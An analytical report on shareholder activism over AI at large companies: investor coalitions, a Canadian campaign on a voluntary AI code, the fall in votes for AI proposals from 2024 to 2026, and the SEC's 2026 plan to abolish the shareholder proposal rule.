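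ISS's rule protects the right to vote on a proposal, whatever its subject. If ISS has kept the rule since the SEC ended its no-action letters, a company that omits an AI proposal now needs the filer's agreement or a court ruling to keep ISS from opposing its directors. Glass Lewis has dropped a similar rule, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*.

Glass Lewis also plans to give different recommendations to clients with different priorities, such as those who favour management and those who focus on sustainability, so it could advise some clients to vote for an AI proposal and others to vote against it. Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems that will make voting decisions.

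### How a coalition works

A manager with a small stake can ask for more attention by joining others. The largest coalition devoted to AI is probably the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, launched in 2022. PRI (2025) describes how it works:

1. Members agree on a shared request.
2. Small groups of investors write to selected companies.
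3. If a company agrees to meet, they ask for evidence of what it does.
4. Members compare progress on quarterly calls and on a shared online platform.

If a company doesn't respond, investors can approach its board, name it publicly or file a proposal. An investor who misses the filing deadline must wait another year, which limits the time for talks. Each coalition member decides for itself whether to file and how to vote.

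Since 2024 the shared request has had four parts, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). A company should publish

- its ethical principles for AI,
- who governs and oversees its AI,
- how it puts the principles into practice, and
- how it assesses AI's impact, especially on human rights.

Investors can also use a longer list of questions to request evidence of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The list also includes a preference for an AI governance body with the power to veto or change products. That power is the item most relevant to restraint, because such a body could stop a release.

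The coalition claims 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management, but it lists one of them, the Church of England Pensions Board, as a former member. The $11.3 trillion covers everything the members manage, not just their shares in AI companies. Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International lead the investor group. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, Legal & General, Railpen and Norway's fund aren't on the list.

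The Investor Alliance for Human Rights has observer status in the coalition, which helps the two avoid sending companies duplicate requests. It also runs its own talks with technology companies, using a public ranking of their digital rights records. Coalition members have promoted their work at a conference of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a US network of religious and other investors.

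Open MIC focuses on shareholder proposals. In 2023, neither Alphabet nor Amazon contacted the group about the proposals it supported, according to its report *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023). Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together challenged 28 proposals at the SEC in 2022 but only six in 2023. Open MIC suspected that the companies had begun lobbying other shareholders instead, perhaps asking some to abstain.

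### What the coalition has achieved

By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies that investors had approached had responded, and 31 had agreed to meet. The 52 include companies that merely acknowledged a letter, so that figure overstates the coalition's access. Alphabet and Amazon are counted as having responded, but the World Benchmarking Alliance says that they, Apple and Meta all avoided real dialogue. Microsoft was the only American cloud giant to engage seriously, and it let investors meet its chief responsible AI officer.

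The coalition first pressed companies to publish AI principles. Of the 44 companies it initially approached, 19 did so within about a year and a half. Among the 200 technology companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance assesses, the number with public principles rose from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later. It had reached only 77 by January 2026, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

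Some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or accelerated their decision to publish AI principles. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition launched, and governments were drafting AI laws, so companies had other reasons to publish. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025. Four (HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow and Tele2) had responded to the coalition, two (Analog Devices and MTN) had been targeted but hadn't responded, and the other three weren't targets. These numbers are too small to show whether the coalition's pressure made a difference, but some companies do publish principles without talking to it.

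The World Benchmarking Alliance calls publishing AI principles a "safe" disclosure. Companies have been much slower to meet the harder requests. None of the 200 companies showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems.

Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized firms that build AI into business software, partly because their managers are easier to reach. It argues that these firms shape how people use AI. The firms can add safeguards to their own products, but they don't decide whether a frontier developer trains a more dangerous model.

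### The Canadian campaign

In 2025, the Canadian shareholder group MÉDAC called on 14 companies, including the country's biggest banks and the retailer Dollarama, to sign the federal government's voluntary code on generative AI. Signatories promise to reduce risks, test systems by attacking them and keep track of harms. The code had 46 signatories at the time, including the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to MoneySense's *Shareholders push for ethical AI use at Canada’s biggest companies*.

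MÉDAC lost all nine votes that took place. According to PRI, support ranged from 3.68 per cent at the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis to 17.4 per cent at TD Bank, with 12.89 per cent at National Bank. A proposal at Netflix on disclosing AI use and following ethical guidelines had won 43.3 per cent.

Several companies told MÉDAC that they already had AI policies. Some also objected that the government had designed the code mainly for AI developers. MÉDAC's director general, Willie Gagnon, replied that companies that don't develop AI had signed it too. The objection is still partly valid, because a bank that buys a chatbot can't control how the developer trained it.

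MÉDAC withdrew its proposals at five or more companies after talks. At one of them, Laurentian Bank, it had asked only that the bank sign the code of conduct. The supporting statement cited a 2023 letter from AI leaders about the risk of human extinction, according to PRI's *Advanced Generative AI Systems and Code of Conduct*. The statement calls the letter a request for a moratorium, even though it describes the letter as asking the world to make reducing that risk a priority.

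Many banks told MÉDAC they would sign soon, but only CIBC had signed when MoneySense reported on the campaign. In 2026, AI proposals in Canada were still few and mostly concerned board oversight, according to Mondaq (2026). Bank of Montreal shareholders rejected one.

### What did the companies concede?

Outsiders may learn little from a withdrawal, as happened at Power Corporation of Canada, a holding company with insurance and investment businesses. In its first proposal there, MÉDAC asked the company to join the code and won 4.59 per cent of the votes of ordinary "subordinate voting" shares. That figure excludes any shares with extra votes, so insiders' extra voting power can't explain the low result.

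MÉDAC made a more flexible request the next year, asking Power Corporation to sign the code or adopt an equivalent "public and verifiable" policy, according to PRI's *AI AND CODE OF CONDUCT at Power Corporation of Canada*. The policy would explain how the company used generative AI, assess the risks, set up audits and require a yearly progress report. McLauchlan reports that MÉDAC withdrew the proposal after talking to the company. Neither account gives the terms. Power Corporation may have agreed to publish a policy, or it may have persuaded MÉDAC that the proposal was unnecessary.

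SHARE's talks with a large Canadian software company had a clearer result. AI was central to the business, but the board wasn't formally responsible for overseeing it. After the talks, the company added AI oversight to its board charter and promised to disclose more about its use of AI in its annual sustainability report. But SHARE wouldn't name the company, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise.

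Shareholders complained that government agencies were using Microsoft's products to violate human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. In response, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the investigation's methods, findings and recommendations. World Benchmarking Alliance considers this the only published assessment that comes close to its standard.

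### The case for private talks

Outsiders can't easily judge how much private engagement achieves. BlackRock's stewardship team met 2,018 companies in the year to June 2026, and Vanguard's engaged with 1,336 in 2025, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report*. BlackRock sorts its meetings into five broad subjects, none of them AI, so its figures wouldn't show whether it had asked Alphabet to delay a risky model.

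Investors who prefer private talks argue that they get more from companies this way. The coalition's records offer some support, since 17 companies responded to investors but not to the World Benchmarking Alliance's public assessment. A company may speak more freely about its weaknesses when it doesn't expect the press to report them. But another 19 companies responded to the assessment and not to investors, and they tended to be much larger. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have not talked seriously with the coalition even in private.

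The World Benchmarking Alliance has concluded that more public pressure is needed. It published which companies responded and which didn't, and now recommends that investors consider filing shareholder proposals where a powerful company is secretive and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

Investors could also keep talks confidential and publish the outcome afterwards. SHARE could name the software company without revealing what anyone said in the meetings. Other shareholders could then read the new charter and check whether the promised disclosure appeared.

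## Why has support for proposals on technology risks fallen?

Support for AI proposals fell in two stages, apparently for different reasons. Between 2024 and 2025, investors became less willing to back the kinds of requests they had supported before, probably in part because of political pressure on American fund managers and proxy advisers. The smaller fall in 2026 came mainly from a change in the mix of proposals, since those resubmitted from 2025 won about as much support as before.

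### How far support fell

Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4 per cent of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. Support for environmental and social proposals on all subjects has been falling since 2021.

The table compares the two trends, using Morningstar data from Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, and ISS data from Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*. The last column, from Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, shows how many environmental and social proposals ISS recommended. "Anti-ESG" proposals come from conservative filers who object to companies' environmental and social commitments.

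| Year | All environmental and social proposals, Stewart (%) | All environmental and social proposals, Mishra (%) | The same without anti-ESG proposals, Mishra (%) | AI proposals at three companies, Glass Lewis (%) | Share backed by ISS, Westcott (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 | – | – | – | 68 |
| 2024 | 16 | 15.5 | – | 21.4 | 43 |
| 2025 | 13 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 2026 | – | 9.7 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 13 |

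Investors' average support for shareholder proposals overall held at 23 per cent in 2025, even as their support for climate proposals halved to 11 per cent, according to Glass Lewis' *The Evolving Investor Approach to Climate* (2025).

The figure of 21.4 per cent for AI proposals in 2024 probably exaggerates the fall. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) lists six AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that spring, which averaged about 14 per cent support and won no more than 19 per cent. Glass Lewis may have included other companies that year, because the ten AI proposals the paper lists across all companies in the first half of 2024 average about 21 per cent. If the 2024 figure is based only on the six votes, support fell by about four percentage points in 2025 rather than nearly twelve.

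Stewart and Meng estimate that the misinformation request at Meta won 54 per cent of outside shareholders' votes in 2024. Requests about AI-driven advertising that year won 48 per cent of these votes at Alphabet and 46 per cent at Meta. No AI proposal at either company came close to those results in 2026.

### The same request in different years

Average support can fall because shareholders change their minds or because the proposals on the ballot change. Comparing votes on the same request in different years helps to separate the two causes.

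| Company and request | Earlier vote (%) | Later vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: data centres and climate promises | 20.1 (2025) | 18.4 (2026) |
| Alphabet: training data | 12.4 (2025) | 12.3 (2026) |
| Meta: training data | 9.9 (2025) | 10.2 (2026) |
| Alphabet: AI misinformation | 18 (2024) | 9.3 (2026) |
| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 7 (2024) | 3.7 (2026) |
| Microsoft: AI misinformation | 21.2 (2023) | 18.7 (2024) |
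| Microsoft: training data | 36.2 (2024) | 13.4 (2025) |

Support for the requests made in both 2025 and 2026 barely changed. Westcott found the same for the data-centre requests at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which averaged 10.5 per cent support in 2025 and 10.9 per cent in 2026.

Other proposals must therefore have lowered the 2026 average. Ten AI proposals at the three companies, excluding the one on surveillance by Alphabet's customers, averaged 7.6 per cent support. That matches Glass Lewis' figure, so these are probably the ten it counted. Five of them were the requests on data centres and training data, which averaged about 11 per cent in both years if Westcott's figures cover the same companies. The other five averaged only 4.2 per cent. They concerned misinformation, board oversight and water use at Alphabet, chatbot data at Meta, and an advisory council for workers at Amazon.

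The workers' council proposal at Amazon alone accounts for a large part of the fall. It won 0.001 per cent of the vote, and without it the 2026 average would be 8.5 per cent. Westcott mentions a proposal made from the floor of Amazon's meeting. If that was the workers' council proposal, it would explain the tiny vote.

The earlier fall looks more like a real change of opinion, although the evidence is thinner. Two requests from Alphabet's 2024 ballot returned in 2026 with about half their earlier support. Independent support for the misinformation request fell from 46 per cent to between 24 and 29 per cent, depending on the estimate. Small changes in wording probably don't explain such a large fall in both requests, though the misinformation proposal, for example, asked for a report in 2024 and an outside assessment in 2026. Most of the loss probably came between the 2024 and 2025 meetings,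 because support for repeated requests changed little afterwards.

Microsoft fits this pattern less well. Support for its misinformation proposal fell only 2.5 points between December 2023 and December 2024, and support for the training-data proposal fell sharply a year later. That sharp drop seems particular to Microsoft, since the same proposal kept its support at Alphabet and Meta.

### What anti-ESG proposals do to the average

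Support for environmental and social proposals as a whole went through the same two stages. Average support fell slightly in 2026, but excluding anti-ESG proposals it rose from 14.3 to 15.2 per cent. Mishra puts average support for anti-ESG proposals at about 1.6 per cent. If their average support was the same in 2025, their share of the environmental and social proposals voted on rose from just under 30 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is enough to explain the whole fall.

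*ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Stewart, 2025) found that average support for conventional environmental and social proposals, which exclude the anti-ESG ones, fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025. The changed mix, with more conservative proposals, can't explain that fall, but many of the conventional proposals may also have been weaker.

Conservative groups submitted 152 proposals in 2026, 13 per cent more than the year before, by Westcott's count. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that these groups' proposals made up about a fifth of those shareholders voted on, and that none passed. Many challenged diversity programmes or climate commitments. In 2025 the groups tended to ask companies to consider abolishing their diversity programmes, whereas in 2026 they more often asked for a report on the programmes' financial return. Three proposals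 for such a report averaged 1 per cent of the vote.

These groups have won concessions even though their proposals get few votes. The National Center for Public Policy Research settled with AT&T, Chevron, PepsiCo and two drug companies in 2026. Most of the companies agreed to state that they base their sustainability investments on rigorous financial analysis.

Technology companies received 28 per cent of anti-ESG filers' proposals, more than any other sector, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). AI and data privacy were among the most common subjects. The National Legal and Policy Center's training-data request is the main exception to the low votes, so an average that excludes conservative filers also excludes the most popular AI request at Alphabet and Meta.

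Improper use of data also worries people on the left, and ISS recommended voting for the request at both companies. ISS opposed three proposals from left-leaning filers at Alphabet, on misinformation, surveillance and board oversight, and all three won fewer votes. Cooley found that anti-ESG proposals in general averaged 24 per cent support with ISS's backing and 3 per cent without it. Investors seem to care more about the request and the adviser's view than about the filer's politics.

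### Which investors changed sides

BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard can't have caused much of the fall in support for AI proposals, because they had almost no support to withdraw. Of the 15 AI proposals from December 2023 to early 2025 that Stewart and Meng examined, BlackRock backed one and the other two managers backed none.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had already withdrawn most of their support for environmental and social proposals. BlackRock and Vanguard cut theirs sharply in 2023, as Morningstar reported at the time, while State Street's rose that year and fell later. Six large American managers, including these three, backed 46 per cent of well-supported environmental and social proposals in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2024.

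Smaller managers followed in 2025. The table, from Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), gives the percentage of votes that selected managers cast for environmental and social proposals at large and medium-sized US companies. Each year ends in June.

| Manager | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BlackRock | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| State Street | 19.0 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
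| Invesco | 28.6 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| Northern Trust | 71.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Victory Capital | 66.8 | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Allspring | 38.9 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| Principal | 40.1 | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| MFS | 27.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| Fidelity | 11.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Neuberger Berman | 24.8 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Average of 50 US managers | 30.8 | 23.5 | 16.0 |

Victory Capital's support fell from 58 per cent to 2 per cent in a year, so it almost certainly changed its policy. Worse proposals alone couldn't explain the drop, since Neuberger Berman voted on much the same ballots and supported more proposals than before.

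The records don't show which managers stopped supporting AI proposals specifically. Principal, MFS and Fidelity had been the strongest American supporters, each backing more than 70 per cent of the AI proposals in Stewart and Meng's list. Principal's support for environmental and social proposals more than halved in 2025 and MFS's also fell, so AI proposals may have lost some of that support. Fidelity's support hardly changed. It had always been selective about social proposals and apparently thought the AI ones were better than most.

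European managers are a useful comparison because they vote on the same proposals and read the same company reports. Stewart looked only at proposals that won at least 30 per cent of independent votes. Over three years, average support for these fell by 11 points to 31 per cent among 20 American managers, and by 3 points to 91 per cent among 18 European managers. If weaker proposals or better reporting had caused the fall in American support, European support should have fallen further than it did.

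But the Europeans also voted for fewer proposals of all kinds. A smaller group of eight European managers backed 60 per cent of shareholder proposals in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2025. This suggests the ballot did contain more proposals that even sympathetic investors disliked. Norway's sovereign wealth fund gave the same explanation for its own fall in support.

Investors might have moved their objections elsewhere, for example to director elections. The Conference Board's *Shareholder Proposals Take a Tumble in the 2025* (2025) attributes the change to a greater focus on "company-specific risks and direct engagement". Voting records don't show more opposition to directors. The 50 American managers backed 96.1 per cent of directors in 2025, up from 95.1 per cent two years earlier. In 2026 Majority Action urged votes against directors at four utilities, partly because the utilities were burning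 more gas to power data centres, but every targeted director won at least 89 per cent of the vote. Investors may be putting more pressure on companies in private, but outsiders can't check this.

### Pressure on managers and proxy advisers

Politicians and regulators gave American asset managers reasons to avoid environmental and social causes. Republican state attorneys general investigated climate alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers. Many members left, and the alliances closed or largely gave up their work. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard under antitrust law, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production.

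Federal pressure followed in February 2025, when SEC staff cast doubt on whether investors that press management in meetings could keep disclosing their stakes on Schedule 13G. This short form is for large investors that don't seek to influence control of a company, and it is less demanding than the alternative, Schedule 13D. Zepralka and colleagues, who are lawyers at Mayer Brown, report that many index investors changed how they dealt with companies. The guidance concerned engagement, so any effect on votes would have been indirect, but it came just before the 2025 shareholder meetings at which support fell.

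Stewart thinks political and regulatory action in 2025 probably discouraged some American managers from supporting these proposals. Mishra, writing for ISS, says that some investors may have pulled back "due to fear of a politically motivated backlash". Managers rarely admit to this motive, so the best evidence is the gap between American and European voting. That comparison is imperfect because European managers with American clients faced some of the same pressure.

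The largest managers cut their support for shareholder proposals before the Texas suit and the federal action in 2025, so neither can explain that decline. Earlier pressure from the states may have contributed, but voting records can't distinguish its effect from that of BlackRock's stated objection that proposals had become too prescriptive.

Proxy advisers withdrew support more abruptly than most investors did. ISS recommended voting for 43 per cent of environmental and social proposals in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025. In 2026, according to Cooley, social proposals won an average of 34 per cent of the vote with ISS's backing and 10 per cent without it. If ISS's advice caused the whole 24-point gap, the drop in its recommendations would have cut average support by about 8 points. Support actually fell by about 5 points in 2025, so some of the gap must arise because ISS recommends proposals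 that investors already like. Even so, the drop in recommendations could explain much of the fall in support.

ISS's *2025 United States Proxy Season Review* (2025) also attributes lower support to prescriptive proposals, better company disclosure and the growing number of anti-ESG proposals. These could also explain ISS's own recommendations, but it is hard to believe that proposals deteriorated so much in a single year.

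President Trump issued his executive order on proxy advisers in December 2025, after the steepest fall in support. The order accused them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and directed the SEC to review its rules on them. A month later, a senior SEC official questioned whether an investment adviser that routinely follows a proxy adviser's standard recommendations is doing its duty to clients. There is no sign yet that either step led ISS to reduce its support further, since it backed slightly more environmental and social proposals in 2026 than in 2025.

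State laws have affected some advisers more directly. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring proxy advisers to disclose more about their advice, and more than a dozen other states have pursued similar laws. Federal courts have blocked such laws in Texas, Indiana and Kansas after ISS and Glass Lewis challenged them, but the Texas order protects only those two firms. As You Sow, which also offers a voting policy to investors, responded to the Texas law by temporarily voting with management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas. Tesla is one of these companies, so investors using that policy would automatically oppose any AI proposal its board opposed.

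### More demanding proposals or better disclosure?

Investors were complaining about prescriptive proposals before many proposals addressed AI. *How Have the Top U.S. Asset Managers Voted in 2022?* (2023) reports that support for important environmental and social proposals fell from 53 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2022 amid such complaints.

Climate proposals in 2026 suggest that asking for less helps. Their average support rose from 12.1 to 18.2 per cent, which Westcott attributes to milder versions of common requests. The most successful, a proposal on reporting greenhouse gas emissions at the housebuilder NVR, won 47.1 per cent.

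The same is true of AI proposals, but this doesn't explain why their support fell. In 2024, requests to change board committees won 19 per cent of independent votes at Alphabet and 11 per cent at Amazon, while the other proposals on Stewart and Meng's list averaged 32 per cent. But filers were already making both kinds of request when support was high, and most AI proposals in 2026 still asked only for a report or an assessment.

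Better disclosure is a common reason for voting against AI proposals. BlackRock said it voted against the 2024 oversight proposal at Alphabet because the company "already has policies in place to address these issues". Schroders and Legal & General also thought the board's oversight was adequate. Aberdeen voted for the proposal, arguing in effect that the audit committee's written duties should mention AI because Alphabet's annual report named it as a risk.

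These explanations date from a year when AI proposals did comparatively well, so they can account for the fall only if companies have improved a great deal since then. Microsoft might have done so on training data, but Norway's fund still found Alphabet's reporting on misinformation inadequate in 2026, and few technology companies have started publishing AI principles since September 2024.

### Are investors too keen on AI profits?

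Support may have fallen because investors who expect large profits from AI oppose anything that could slow it down, but there is little direct evidence for this. The explanation also fits the timing poorly, because enthusiasm for AI was already high in spring 2024, when these proposals received the most support.

Stewart and Meng found no manager that explained a vote against an AI proposal by calling the subject immaterial. American managers backed well-supported AI proposals 41 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for other well-supported environmental and social proposals. Managers are unlikely to admit ignoring a risk for profit, but these votes suggest that many took the risk seriously.

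Support for the data-centre requests at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta stayed flat in 2026, while support for climate proposals in general recovered. Investors may have been reluctant to question spending on AI. But at Digital Realty Trust, a data-centre owner whose business depends on the AI boom, support for a report on water risks rose from 10.4 per cent in 2025 to 22.5 per cent in 2026.

The clearest demands for faster AI adoption have come from activist hedge funds, which buy stakes in companies to press for changes. In 2026 Irenic Capital urged Snap to cut costs by adopting AI faster, and in April Snap announced it would lay off 16 per cent of its full-time staff and expand its use of AI. Starboard Value made a similar demand of TripAdvisor and won four of its ten board seats in a settlement.

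## Will shareholders keep the right to file proposals?

Shareholders can probably still put AI proposals on the ballot at the spring 2027 meetings, but they may lose that right soon afterwards. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that makes companies print qualifying proposals in their proxy statements. The public had until 20 November to comment, and the commissioners have not yet taken a final vote. All of them are Republican appointees, so Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thinks they will likely approve the plan, perhaps with a few changes.

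A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will affect the 2027 season, but McRitchie (2026) writes in *Lobby Day* that the vote could come before the season starts. Investors who file at Alphabet by Christmas therefore can't be sure that the rule will still protect their proposals in June. McRitchie, who files proposals himself, wants the current rule to cover any proposals investors have already submitted.

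### How SEC staff stepped back

In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to omit proposals as micromanagement and withdrew guidance that had favoured filers. Many companies were already dealing with that spring's proposals when the change came. *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that a month later staff let five companies omit proposals about lobbying.

In October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins questioned whether Delaware law lets shareholders vote on advisory proposals at all, and he invited companies to seek SEC staff's agreement to omit them on that ground. Nearly all AI proposals are advisory, so the argument could have let Delaware companies leave them off the ballot. No company had tried it by June 2026, according to Zepralka and colleagues.

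On 17 November 2025 SEC staff stopped judging nearly every other ground for exclusion, citing limited resources after the government shutdown and saying that companies already had plenty of guidance. On 14 August 2026 they also ended the exception for Atkins's argument and the no-objection letters that had replaced their rulings. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) argues that the August change is smaller than it looks, because staff had never reviewed a company's case before issuing a letter.

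Atkins said after the 2026 season that "the world did not end" when staff stopped replying, and some evidence supports him. By mid-June companies had printed 66 per cent of known proposals, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, according to a law firm's count in Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to eliminate shareholder proposal rule, shift power to states* (2026).

### AI proposals in the first season without staff review

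Zepralka and colleagues counted about 789 proposals submitted by shareholders in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. But AI proposals rose from 12 in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and on average about 90 per cent of them reached a vote. AI proposals still reached ballots after the staff's withdrawal, though some investors may have decided not to file.

*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) found that companies filed 48.5 per cent fewer notices to exclude proposals, while the number of proposals that went to a vote fell by only 12.4 per cent. Part of the drop in notices was a return to normal after 2025, when companies filed unusually many, including 44 against a single individual's proposals. Companies also feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Many decided that excluding a proposal likely to win little support wasn't worth the trouble, according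 to Mondaq (2026).

This caution benefited asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors more than advocacy groups, which file many of the AI proposals. The share of notices aimed at those investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at advocacy groups hardly changed.

The change had a clearer effect at Amazon. Glass Lewis found that in 2025, SEC staff agreed with the company on only five of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude. In 2026, without staff review, none of the seven proposals it tried to exclude reached a vote.

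One of those seven concerned AI. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked for a report on whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services matched the company's responsible AI policy. The request named no customer, but the supporting argument concerned the Israeli military and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*.

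Amazon's lawyer argued that the proposal covered the same subject as the group's earlier ones. The last of those won 16.8 per cent of the vote in 2024, less than the 25 per cent the subject needed to be put to a vote again. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported that Amazon received its no-objection letter 11 days after the lawyer wrote.

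Grogan-Fenn thinks staff might well have accepted the argument under the old process. But the 2024 proposal was about whether Amazon's technology contributed to human rights violations, and the new one was about whether Amazon followed its own policy. The filers could once have asked staff to treat these as different subjects, but in 2026 they would have had to go to court.

Apple's ballot had six shareholder proposals in 2024, four in 2025 and one in 2026. The 2026 ballot was the first since 2023 without an AI proposal. Grogan-Fenn suspects that the staff's retreat helped persuade some filers to withdraw their proposals, but filers may also withdraw after winning a concession.

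### What the SEC would change

The SEC wants to leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's charter and bylaws. Existing state law doesn't require companies to print the proposals.

| | Before November 2025 | Now | If the SEC abolishes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company may omit a proposal | SEC staff, in practice | The company, unless the filer sues | The company, within state law and its bylaws |
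| Where shareholders find the proposal | The company's proxy statement | The company's proxy statement | The filer's own materials, unless the company agrees to print it |
| Who pays to send it to shareholders | The company | The company | The filer, unless the company agrees to print it |

A filer can already bypass the company by sending shareholders its own voting form, or proxy card. If it sends the card to holders of enough shares to pass the proposal, the company can't decide how to vote on the proposal with the shares of people who return the company's card instead. The SEC would remove this limit by amending another regulation, Rule 14a-4. The company could then vote those shares, but it would have to describe the proposal in its proxy statement, say how it planned to vote, and give shareholders a box to tick to opt out (Mondaq, 2026).

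Suppose shareholders with 15 per cent of the votes use the filer's card to vote for a proposal, and another 5 per cent use it to vote against. The remaining 80 per cent return the company's card, which omits the proposal. Today the company can't cast that 80 per cent on the proposal, so it passes by 15 to 5 if only votes for and against count. Under the amendment, if holders of a tenth of that 80 per cent tick the box, the company can cast the other 72 per cent against. The proposal then loses by 77 to 15.

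The SEC argues that the box would give shareholders more control, because they have no such choice now. McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent. His objection matters even when a proposal has no chance of passing, because an advisory vote works by showing the board how many investors are unhappy. In the example, the board could report that 84 per cent of votes went against the proposal, although most of the shareholders counted in that figure had expressed no view on it.

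In a companion proposal, the SEC would stop accepting investors' open letters to fellow shareholders as official filings. Investors could presumably still publish them on their own websites.

### The SEC's reasons and the replies

The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues mainly that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC regulate how companies and others ask for shareholders' votes. The SEC now argues that this doesn't let it decide which subjects shareholders may put to a vote, and that state law governs that question.

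The SEC also gives practical reasons for abolishing the rule. When it adopted the rule in 1942, proposals were few and cheap to handle, and management generally supported them. Companies now spend management time and legal fees on proposals that shareholders mostly reject. The SEC estimates that abolition would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. It adds that technology has made it easier for filers to contact other shareholders themselves.

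At the SEC's average cost per proposal, the four proposals on Microsoft's December 2026 ballot would cost the company about $200,000. The actual cost may be higher because Microsoft also spends time lobbying large investors. Either amount is trivial for Microsoft but could matter to a small company.

The SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a return 1.3 per cent higher than expected. This is weak evidence for the value of AI proposals, because none has passed at a large AI company. Their benefits would come from what companies disclose or change in response to a minority vote, which is much harder to price.

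The SEC also argues that filers often pursue interests that most shareholders don't share. This argument has some force on AI, because the median AI proposal in 2026 won only about 10 per cent of the vote. Hester Peirce, a commissioner, wants filers to have "some meaningful economic stake" in the company. But the 2025 Microsoft proposal on customers' misuse of its technology won more than a quarter of the vote, even though its filers owned a tiny fraction of the company. A much higher ownership requirement could have kept other investors from voting on a question that many of them cared about.

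The SEC's weakest reason is that the rule forces it to make judgements about state law. Staff had already stopped making those judgements, and the rule still worked. In July 2026 a group of investors asked the SEC to consider keeping the rule without no-action letters, according to ESG Dive. Companies and filers had just completed a season roughly that way, and Atkins himself was pleased with how it went.

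Public pension funds as well as campaigners oppose the SEC's plan to abolish the shareholder proposal rule. Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller and the trustee of its pension fund, argues that the rule lets institutions raise financially significant risks directly with boards (*DiNapoli opposes SEC plan to end shareholder proposal rule*, 2026). Webb (2026) reported in *US state pension funds warn of proposal disruptions after SEC move* that funds in Florida, Wisconsin and Connecticut were concerned about the SEC's retreat before it proposed to abolish the rule. SOC Investment Group, which has filed proposals on AI spending for 2027, also opposes the plan.

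Losing the rule would affect conservative filers too. Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, whose training-data request has been among the most popular AI proposals, wants to preserve a voice for the "smallest long-term owners".

### What state law would allow

A new Texas law could require investors to hold as much as $1 million in shares to file a proposal, compared with as little as $2,000 under the federal rule. A religious order that has held $50,000 of stock for a year could file under the federal rule, but not at a company such as Tesla if the full Texas requirement applied there.

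Elsewhere, much would depend on bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. Many companies have advance notice bylaws, which set deadlines and conditions for raising business at a meeting. These bylaws let a shareholder present a proposal but don't oblige the company to include it in its proxy statement. A board that disliked AI proposals could make the conditions stricter, although shareholders might sue or vote against directors.

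States could also pass new laws. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects both companies and activists to lobby them, and reports that activists fear a "race to the bottom" in which states make proposals harder to raise. The SEC concedes that the transition could be "bumpy".

Atkins's doubts about Delaware law would matter more. If a Delaware court agreed that advisory proposals aren't a proper subject for a vote, a filer might be unable to bring one to the meeting even after paying to contact every shareholder.

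### Could a court or Congress save the rule?

Opponents will probably sue if the SEC abolishes the rule. A&O Shearman calls the question of the agency's authority complex and expects the answer to depend on how much freedom a court thinks Congress gave the SEC in telling it to protect investors. If the rule is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for much of its history. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* lists rule-making documents, including ones from 1976 and 1983, in which the SEC affirmed that it had this authority.

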